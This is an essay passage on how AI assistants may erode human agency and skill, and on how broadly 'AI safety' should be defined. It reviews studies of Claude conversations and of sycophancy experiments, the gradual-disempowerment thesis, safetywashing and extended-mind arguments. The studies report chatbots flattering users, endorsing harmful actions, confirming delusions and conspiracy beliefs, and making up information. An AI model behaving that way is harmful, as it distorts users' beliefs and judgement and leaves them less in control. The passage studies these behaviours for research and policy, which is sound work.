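The hard limit in the simulation suggests a better design, because it restricts the adviser's influence on people's wishes but leaves them free to act on the wishes they have. Under such a limit, Nadia's assistant could plan any career she brought to it but could not keep steering her towards films. After a year and a half of weekly advice, though, it would be hard to tell her own wishes from the ones the assistant gave her. It could at least tell her that she has chosen a film forty weeks in a row, each time after a recommendation, and let her decide what that means. Legal bans on manipulation might not cover an assistant like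 hers, because it never deceives or pressures her. However, researchers have begun to test how well chatbots support human agency.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team used software that summarises conversations in bulk.

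They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to think the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting the economy above the environment. Or it might write a public comment on her behalf that misrepresents her views.

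Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which is the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. An AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model then rated the rest from none to severe. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

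| What the team looked for | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

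These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. At least moderate potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

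Users usually asked for what they got and rarely objected to it. Some asked Claude whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted its answer. Others had it write the full text of messages to partners or relatives, then sent them. A few regretted this at once and told Claude "it wasn't me". In the worst cases, Claude agreed with people who believed that a conspiracy was following them, and their stories became more elaborate as the conversation went on.

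The study supports part of the argument about intentions. Some people hand their judgement to an AI, and a small number act in ways they later disown. But the team studied each conversation separately, so it could not see anyone's options narrow over time. Nadia's 72 conversations would each have counted as harmless, and she would not have appeared in the figures. The team also could not know what people would have done without Claude. A friend might have been just as quick to call somebody's boyfriend toxic.

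The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher approval rate than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, partly because many had said they regretted it, but above average when users had come to believe something false. Users can tell when they regret sending a message, but they don't notice that a belief is false while they still hold it. This is the study's best evidence that people can be satisfied with a conversation without noticing that it left them with less control.

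Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year. The team could not say why. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether trying to please people pushes AI towards disempowering them. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply, which suggests that the preference model did not strongly reward disempowerment.

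This result counts against the claim that systems built to satisfy people are bound to reduce their agency. But it comes from only one test, which looked at single replies and used a preference model that developers had also trained to reward honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the replies people were predicted to like also did not reduce the problem, so the result is not reassuring.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

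Experiments can prove that a chatbot changed someone's mind, which conversation records cannot do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 AI models flatter their users. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a large set of harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature.

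The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or to criticise it.

People who received the flattering replies were more convinced that they had been right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale for imagined quarrels and about 1 point for real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1 to 1.5 points for imagined quarrels and half a point for real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

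These results did not depend on whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, or on whether people were told it came from a human or an AI. Participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but the advice swayed them just as much, so labelling AI advice may do little to protect people's judgement.

They also rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little commercial reason to make their chatbots less flattering. The participants' preference fits the ratings that Claude's users gave and follows the same pattern as Nadia's case: advice that worsens a person's judgement can make her more satisfied with the adviser.

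The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody checked who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The paper's title mentions dependence, but the team measured only whether people intended to return after a single session. Developers have also replaced many of the models in both this study and the Claude study, so current rates may differ.

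Evidence about longer use is thinner. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from an AI, and neither trial found a lasting benefit to well-being. That is a reason to doubt the value of the advice, but it isn't evidence that anyone became unable to manage without it.

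AI can also change people's minds for the better. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. The AI influenced their judgement, as the diagram with loops predicts, but it left them with a more accurate view of the world and so a better chance of getting what they wanted. Influence alone is therefore a poor measure of lost control. It also matters whether the influence makes people's beliefs more accurate and whether they would accept it if they knew about it.

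### Institutions that stop needing people

People could keep their judgement and values and still lose control if the institutions around them no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen to a whole society. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and the Claude study.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people, since firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. They think this dependence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI systems took over the work, institutions could carry on with much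 less reason to serve people.

Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose out to faster rivals that let AI decide. As wages shrank, people would spend less, and businesses would produce less of what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens' cooperation less, and automated police and soldiers would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. In culture, AI systems would create and select more of what people read and watch. Until now, very destructive ideologies have tended to die out along with the communities they ruined, but one that AI systems kept spreading could survive without a healthy community.

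People can still lose control even if one institution keeps the others in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect people's spending, but citizens who once funded the state would now live on its payments, and the government would have more power over them than they had over it.

This can happen even if every AI system obeys its owner and nobody's wishes change, so the scenario does not depend on the argument about intentions. A worker who knows what he wants and has never taken a chatbot's advice still loses influence if no employer needs him and no politician has to listen to him.

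Most of this is a forecast, and the economy still depends heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and that consumer spending is about 70%. Both shares would have to fall a long way before the scenario came true.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that states serve people because they need them. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and many states expanded schooling and political rights when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which stayed a democracy after it found oil, although its democracy was older than its oil industry and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Retired people are another exception, since they do little paid work but politicians still compete for their votes. Political rights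 can evidently outlast a person's economic usefulness, at least while most other people remain useful. We don't know whether those rights would survive if almost nobody were economically useful, because no society has been in that situation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption could fail if investment collapsed, or if voters demanded limits while they still had the power to get them. Kulveit and colleagues respond to hopes of resistance by arguing that those who hold back will lose to those who don't. This is convincing for companies, which can go bankrupt, but less so for countries, which seldom disappear because a neighbour's economy grew faster. Military competition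 could still put countries under similar pressure.

Researchers could check the forecast as events unfold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. If labour's share fell steeply and governments became less responsive to their citizens, the central claim would look much stronger, but it would probably be wrong if citizens kept their influence despite a fall in labour's share.

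## The case for keeping AI safety narrow

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track wages, company decisions and popular culture, which would extend AI safety far beyond crashes and explosions. Some critics accept that AI may weaken people's skills or influence, but don't want the field to call such losses safety problems. They fear that "safety" will no longer have a definite meaning, and that work on preventing disasters will lose time, money and political support.

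### How the meaning of safety has spread

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" to describe how the meanings of words about harm gradually broaden. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. People later applied the word to milder cases, such as a single or unintended act, which Haslam calls vertical creep. They also applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or abusing someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

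Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" in discussions of AI has expanded horizontally, to cover more kinds of harm, and vertically, to cover milder harm. The term now includes social injustice and existential risk. They place the erosion of human agency under existential risk because people who study that subject worry about humanity losing its capacity to create value and meaning, as well as about extinction. They also argue that the threshold for harm to health has dropped from trauma to problems such as anxiety, loneliness and overdependence on chatbots.

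The two researchers describe this change without judging whether it is good or bad overall. Broadening a word's meaning can help people recognise suffering they used to overlook, but it can also trivialise the worst cases.

Existential risk itself extends AI safety beyond the engineers' definition, so a "narrow" field can mean two different things. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish between a field limited to catastrophes from future systems and one limited to the methods of safety engineering. A doctor's lost ability to read scans would concern an engineer, because a patient might die, but it is nowhere near a catastrophe. AI systems that pursue their own goals could cause a catastrophe, but traditional safety engineering has dealt with nothing like them.

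### Complaints about an overloaded field

At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration stretched "safety" beyond threats to life and limb to include human rights and the United Nations' development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), he called the result "a highly unstructured list of concerns". A regulator would struggle to tell from such a list what to do first.

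Tasioulas does not simply support the narrow view, however. He hoped the stretching of the term meant that leaders had realised a focus on existential risk was too restrictive. His Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt criticised the same summit for defining safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Their complaints were opposite probably because Tasioulas was discussing the declaration and Mittelstadt the summit's agenda.

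The technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, makes a more practical objection. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects people from physical harm at work, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check every product for safety and cut carbon emissions. No single agency or profession could do all this well. The objection bears on human skill because the mandate of the then-new US AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to "workforce skills".

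The comparison is a good argument for dividing up the work, but a weaker one for restricting the word "safety". The United States has separate agencies for the safety of workplaces, food and cars, and nobody expects one agency to do another's job just because they share the word. A team studying AI's effects on thinking could likewise have its own staff and methods. It would still compete with other teams for money and attention, which is a more serious concern.

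Some critics fear that broadening AI safety would weaken its political support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that work to prevent this should have a different name from work to make banks' AI systems lend fairly. He suspects that some people broaden the term to shut down work on extinction risk. Others worry that conservatives will come to see AI safety as "woke AI". Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, replied that the field had always been broad and that the British government was the one trying to narrow it. She added that some of the wider concerns, such as young people's mental health, had support in both US parties.

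Britain later narrowed the scope further by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* says some people had come to associate AI safety with ideas such as emotional harm, which it calls "a highly partisan issue". This gives the critics' fear some support, although the Center also points to rivalry with China. The renamed institute focused on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud. That focus would give it no reason to study deskilling, which usually has no perpetrator.

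Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety can be a broad field without neglecting catastrophes. They want funders to judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, so work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most. But funders have no agreed scale for weighing a small chance of disaster against a mild loss of ability among millions of people. Researchers who fear extinction may reasonably prefer a protected budget to competing for funding on that basis every year.

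### When a more capable model passes for a safer one

Another objection is that a vague idea of safety lets companies present ordinary improvements as safety work, which critics call "safetywashing". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen. They gave 26 chat models general tests in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and combined the results into one ability score for each model. They checked whether models that ranked higher on ability also ranked higher on common safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

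| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Answering hard science questions, a test used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

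About half of the safety tests largely measured general ability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had reported one such test as a safety measure, though the test's creators had included it only to check ability.

But a narrower definition would not solve this problem. Scores on tests of how well models follow human preferences, and on tests used in research on supervising very capable AI, correlated closely with general ability. Both subjects are central to the field on almost any definition. Scores on most of the bias tests did not correlate closely with general ability, yet bias is what many critics want to leave out. More capable models did worse on the test for flattery, the subject closest to distorted belief. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so results may differ for newer ones.

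The risk of safetywashing would depend on how a test of human thinking was designed. Suppose a company claimed that its chatbot protected students' minds because students got higher marks when using it. A more capable chatbot would raise those marks even if the students learned nothing. Marks from an exam taken without the chatbot would be much better evidence.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition can mislead the public. A developer that defines safety as preventing future catastrophes can talk about safety constantly while resisting rules on the harm its products do now.

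### What a broader meaning would add

Fearnley and Habli also find benefits in the wider meaning. People who look for more kinds of harm get a fuller picture of the risks, including how one harm leads to another. The wider meaning could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry began using them more than sixty years ago. When "safety" can mean many things, the people writing a safety case have to specify which harms they considered and why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

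The hypothetical clinic would have had to state whether it had considered the risk of its doctors losing the ability to work without the tool. It would then have had to test the doctors without it or admit that it hadn't. But the engineers' definition already gave the clinic a reason to run that test. The broader meaning matters more for a student who never learns to write, because that harm involves no injury.

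In a well-known 2023 article in *Science*, Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued for a broad view of AI safety. They said that, without checks, people use digital technology to gain money and power in ways that damage democracy, justice and human rights, so AI safety must protect these too. In his summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar calls this approach "sociotechnical" safety because it considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

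*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws a similar lesson from disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, where checking only each component's reliability would miss risks in the system as a whole. This is a strong reason to study a wider range of causes but a weaker reason to count a wider range of harms, because radiation made Chernobyl a disaster, however much the reactor's managers contributed to it. By this reasoning, AI safety should study doctors' skills wherever their decline could hurt patients. To include the student as well, Lazar and Nelson need their further claim that safety protects values such as democracy, which critics reject.

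Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety most simply, as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They cite a list of such harms that includes users relying too heavily on models. But their definition leaves open what counts as harm, so someone who thinks forgetting a skill is harmless could accept it and still exclude deskilling.

### Admitting psychological harm but not social harm

In an earlier paper, *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), Fearnley, Habli and eight colleagues argue that AI safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm. They would leave out systemic harm, which means damage to whole communities or social structures.

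Supporters of keeping AI safety narrow mainly argue that safety assessors have to estimate the risk of each harm, which is very hard for something like the erosion of democracy because it happens over years, depends on politics and culture as much as on any product, and doesn't show up in a model's output. Psychological harm is easier to assess because researchers already have tools for measuring distress. There are also precedents for extending safety beyond physical injury. Safety engineers have added environmental damage to their concerns, and British law on online safety defines harm as "physical or psychological".

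The team illustrates the method with a "bow-tie" diagram. An assessor puts an unwanted event, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, in the middle. Causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, and consequences, such as distress, go on the right. The assessor then adds controls on each side. Extra testing might prevent the event, and limits on use might reduce the damage.

It is unclear where loss of skill belongs in this scheme. Fearnley and colleagues list "cognitive atrophy" among the psychological harms that assessors should look for. But they define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and a doctor can lose the ability to read scans without feeling either. They also count the erosion of "mental autonomy" as a systemic harm, which would put it outside AI safety.

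Their discussion of burnout suggests a way to settle this. They treat burnout as a psychological harm partly because it makes people worse at their jobs. One example is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations by telephone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones, so they may burn out sooner and would get less routine practice. If a loss of ability counts as a harm when exhaustion causes it, it could also count when lack of practice does. A critic could answer that burnout is harmful because people suffer, and that their poorer work is only a symptom.

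The practical objection to systemic harm doesn't apply to one person's loss of skill, because an assessor can test that person without the tool. In a bow-tie diagram for the clinic, the central event would be a doctor losing the ability to read scans unaided, with lack of practice on the left as a cause and a missed cancer on the right as a consequence. A gradual decline in how a whole society reasons would be much harder to trace to any product. The team's reasoning therefore supports including skill loss that assessors can measure in individuals, even though its definition of psychological harm does not clearly cover it.

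| Problem | If safety means physical harm only | If it also means psychological harm | If it means any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Only where someone could get hurt | Unclear unless it causes distress | Yes, if the loss is a harm |
| Distorted belief | Only where it could lead to injury | Also where it causes distress, as a delusion may | Yes, if the belief does harm |
| Dependence | Only where it endangers health | Yes, where stopping or continuing causes distress | Yes, if the dependence does harm |
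| Loss of control over decisions | Only where a bad decision could injure someone | Mostly not, if the loss is spread across society | Yes, if losing control is a harm |

### What the label would change

The "safety" label can matter a great deal once somebody writes it into a test or a law, but it changes little before then. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* warns that a narrower legal meaning of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the European Union's high-risk category.

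If AI safety included protecting human cognition, developers would have to test people as well as models. They would need to measure what users could do without the AI before and after months of use, and compare the results with those of people who had not used it. Developers often replace a model within months, so the results of a year-long trial might arrive after the model had been replaced. Before release, they could check only for model behaviour that seems likely to affect cognition, such as whether a tutoring program gives the answer before the student has tried.

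The effect on liability would probably be smaller. Suppose a graduate sues a developer, claiming that four years of using its chatbot left her unable to write. She would have to show what she would otherwise have learned, that the chatbot caused the loss rather than her own choices or her university, and that the law recognises the loss as an injury. A wider legal definition of safety might help her with the third point, but not with the first two.

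Safety regulators can withdraw a car with faulty brakes. Under a broader definition of AI safety, they might also gain the power to withdraw a chatbot that makes its users mentally lazy. Officials would then have to decide how much thinking people ought to do for themselves. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* warned that the "safety" theme could make AI regulation look like a set of technical problems for experts, when it needs wide democratic debate. The objection is especially serious for cognitive harms, because safety engineers have no special knowledge of which abilities make a life go well.

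Other institutions already make such decisions. Schools decide what children must be able to do unaided, and licensing bodies do the same for doctors. Both could require regular tests without AI. Employment law could give trainees time to practise, and consumer law could deal with compulsive design or false claims that a product helps people learn. Employment rules might help the trainee at the hypothetical law firm more than any AI safety team would, because they could require the partner to keep reading her drafts.

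These alternatives work less well for the man who can no longer plan his own week. He isn't taking an exam, no employer is involved, and his assistant may be neither deceptive nor compulsive. Schools and licensing bodies also can't see a product's effects on millions of users or change its default behavior, but its developer can do both. A consumer regulator could fill part of this gap without using the word "safety". It would need the power to demand usage data and the staff to run long trials on people, which is much of what supporters of a broad definition want from AI safety.

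## The case for letting people hand their thinking to machines

A man who can no longer plan his own week might ask why he needs a regulator to protect him. His AI assistant may plan better than he ever did, and he may be glad to have his Sunday evenings free. People who take his side can argue that the assistant has become part of how he thinks, that people have relied on tools for mental work since they learned to write, and that adults have the right to choose the easier way. They can also argue that people with fewer advantages gain even more from these tools.

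### Otto's notebook

In their 1998 philosophy paper *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argued that some thinking happens outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about a second. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

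Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and takes the same walk. We would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

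Otto's notebook and Inga's memory can both fail. He could lose the notebook, and she could suffer a brain injury or be too drunk or sleepy to recall much. Clark and Chalmers care about whether the information is there when a person needs it. If they are right, offloading is not automatically a loss, and a test with the tool switched off examines only part of a mind. The test is still useful for doctors whose tool may fail, but a poor result would not prove that they had become worse thinkers.

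Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case a clear one. A chatbot that a company owns and updates has only some of them.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Does a company's chatbot have it? |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes for heavy users, as long as the company keeps the service running |
| He can get at the information easily | Usually |
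| He accepts what he reads there automatically | Only if the user doesn't check the answers |
| He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there | Rarely, because most answers are new to the user |

They were unsure whether the last feature is essential, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, and few people were like that in 1998.

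Automatic acceptance causes the most trouble. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but people ought to check a chatbot, so *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people who use one well are consulting it, not extending their minds. The users who come closest to Otto are those who believe whatever they read, a habit known as automation bias. Otto can skip the check because he did it when he wrote the entry, whereas a chatbot user who skips it may never have judged the claim. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for cases where people leave an AI system to form and uphold their beliefs.

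Defenders of the theory can relax its conditions. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes some later philosophers who think a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, even if it does nothing the brain does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the idea of an "AI extender", which people need not trust automatically. This idea fits chatbots better, but the paper warns that the extended ability may waste away and that whoever controls the extender may manipulate its user. In this form, the theory no longer gives any assurance that offloading is harmless.

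AI tools also differ from Otto's notebook in who owns them. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who is identical to him from the skin inwards but wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes something false and walks to the wrong place. A company could give millions of people false beliefs in the same way with one update. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* asks whether people should have a say in the design of their extended minds, and what it would mean for part of a mind to contain adverts. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Their argument therefore strengthens the case for protecting people's control over the tools they think with, even though it weakens the case for protecting unaided skill.

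Critics reject the theory for other reasons. In an MIT Sloan article, Professor Eric So says that if we can't think without these machines, "we are not thinking at all". This is too strict, because hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers without pen and paper, and working it out on paper is surely thinking. *Outsourcing thinking* (2026), a blog post, gives a better example, that of a chatbot sending a friend an automatic birthday message. Remembering the birthday oneself means thinking about the friend, which is part of friendship. Clark and Chalmers could accept this, because their theory is about what counts as a belief and leaves open which thoughts people should want to have for themselves.

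### What earlier tools took away and gave back

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story that warns about writing. As *How to Use AI to Make Us Smarter* recounts, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will stop practising recall, and that they will read a great deal and seem wise while understanding little.

Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since few people today could recite a long poem. But writing also let people preserve ideas, criticise them and build on them. Calculators and satellite navigation brought similar but smaller losses and gains. Pupils do less long division and have more time to work out which calculation a problem needs. Drivers may be unable to read a map, but they can keep their eyes on the road. The measured effects are mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites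 reviews in which calculators helped pupils solve problems, and a study linking habitual satellite navigation to worse spatial memory.

In 1911 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead generalised this pattern, arguing that civilisation advances as people learn to do a growing number of important things without thinking about them. He compared thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments. Masley, in *The lump of cognition fallacy*, applies the idea to chatbots. The fallacy is the belief that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so whatever a machine does leaves less for people. Someone who watches a film lets others invent the story, the music and the sets, and usually comes away with more to think about. Masley cooks more ambitious meals by following recipes from the internet.

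The writer Nicholas Carr doubts that people will spend the saved effort on anything better, because relying on machines may weaken the ability to think hard at all. In the 2018 paper *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher Danaher takes this seriously but asks which abilities would suffer. Danaher hated tracking household spending and did it badly. The bank now does it automatically, so Danaher no longer tries, and saves more money every month. Losing a skill like this matters only if the loss spreads to other abilities or affects something valuable in itself. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that it spreads far. They think the worry about particular skills is well grounded, but note that people's basic cognitive abilities seem "stubbornly resistant" to change.

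Danaher suggests avoiding an AI assistant when the task is worthwhile in itself, the loss of ability would be widespread and the practical benefit is slight. All three conditions must hold, so the rule rarely forbids anything. The man with the assistant gets a well-organised life, which is more than a slight benefit, so the rule would let him continue even if planning were worthwhile in itself and he were losing a broad ability.

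A rule like this also requires people to know which tasks are trivial, and they may realize too late that one wasn't. In *Outsourcing thinking*, a blogger recalls studying jazz piano and finding that he or she kept improvising the same few phrases. Memorizing many existing tunes solved the problem, though it looks like work a machine could take over. The blogger also expects that a researcher who handed all project administration to a chatbot would have more time for research but a weaker sense of the project when making a big decision.

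Masley agrees that people should do some thinking themselves. His list includes thinking that builds knowledge they will need later, shows care for someone, is valuable as an experience or would be deceptive to fake. It also includes very important problems where they don't fully trust the helper. *Outsourcing thinking* accepts the whole list, and the two bloggers disagree mainly about how much of life it covers. Masley's examples include homework and messages on dating apps, while his critic would add most personal writing and even planning a holiday.

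Danaher warns against using the *Phaedrus* to dismiss worries about AI. We know that writing turned out well, but we don't yet know whether AI assistants will, and they may change thinking in different ways. Writing stored thoughts and calculators did sums, but people still had to compose the thoughts. *Position* points out that generative AI also explains, combines evidence, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, argue that working with a chatbot can come closer to forming intentions than using any earlier technology did.

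The analogy between AI and earlier tools fails because each earlier tool took over one step and left people the next. A shopkeeper who bought a calculator in 1980 stopped adding up columns of figures and had more time to decide what to stock. Her successor can ask a chatbot what to stock, whether to open a second shop and whether to sell the business. Whitehead wanted people to save their thinking for decisive moments, but a tool that reasons about everything can take over those moments too. People may still choose to keep some decisions for themselves, but we can't predict from the history of calculators how many will.

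Masley partly answers this by comparing chatbots with people instead of tools. Human research assistants reason about many subjects, and nobody thinks they make their employers stupid. The comparison makes a fair point about skill but is less reassuring about control. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks left so much of the government to their chief officials that one of those officials took the throne in 751. Assistants have also always been expensive, so most people have had to do their own thinking, which has given them plenty of practice.

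### The adult who would rather not think

Jun (2026), in *Are we offloading too much of our thinking to AI?*, retells a friend's story about a man at a startup event in San Francisco who wore a small microphone that recorded all his conversations. Every evening, he had software summarise and analyse them. The man said he let Anthropic's Claude Fable do all of his thinking because it was smarter than him and better at critical thinking.

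Even if someone has misjudged the machine he trusts to think for him, it is not obvious that anybody should stop him. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for his own physical or moral good. Friends may argue with him or beg him to reconsider, but not compel him.

Mill would still have disliked the way this man lives. He thought that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no ability beyond an ape's talent for imitation. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss.

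These views fit together because Mill valued liberty partly because it helps people develop. Forcing a man to think for himself would take away one of his choices to give him practice at choosing. Mill's position therefore supports education and persuasion but not a ban. He made an exception for people who try to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. The man with the microphone is far from doing that, since he can unclip the device tomorrow. After ten years he may no longer be able to judge whether he should, which is a reason to make such arrangements easy to leave but not to forbid them.

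A person's consent also has to be real. Danaher borrows a test from the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which people choose autonomously if they understand their reasons for choosing, have enough worthwhile options, and are free from coercion and manipulation. Someone who accepts one answer from a chatbot has not agreed to lose an ability over ten years. If people can't foresee the loss, they have not chosen it, and the paternalism objection does not apply until someone tells them about it. They may still prefer an easier life once they know.

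Children are a different matter, as Mill himself said. He wanted the law to require an education for every child, with public examinations to check the results and fines for fathers who neglected their duty. *From Transcendence to Dependence* (University of Cape Town, 2025) notes that he also believed public education should encourage individuality and not constrain it. A child who has never learned to build an argument has not chosen to give up that skill for ease, because she never had it. Never acquiring a skill is therefore harder to defend as a free choice than losing one as an adult.

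University students are adults, but they have asked for an education. *The AI extended student mind*, by a philosophy teacher, describes prospective students complaining that a ban on ChatGPT makes studying needlessly hard. The teacher replies that a certain kind of deliberate inefficiency makes education meaningful. Students who disagree are free not to enrol, but they can't reasonably expect a certificate for a skill they don't have, because employers and clients will rely on that certificate.

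Professionals owe competence to other people. Mill thought nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Likewise, a surgeon may let a chatbot choose her holidays and novels, but she can't waive her patients' right to competent care.

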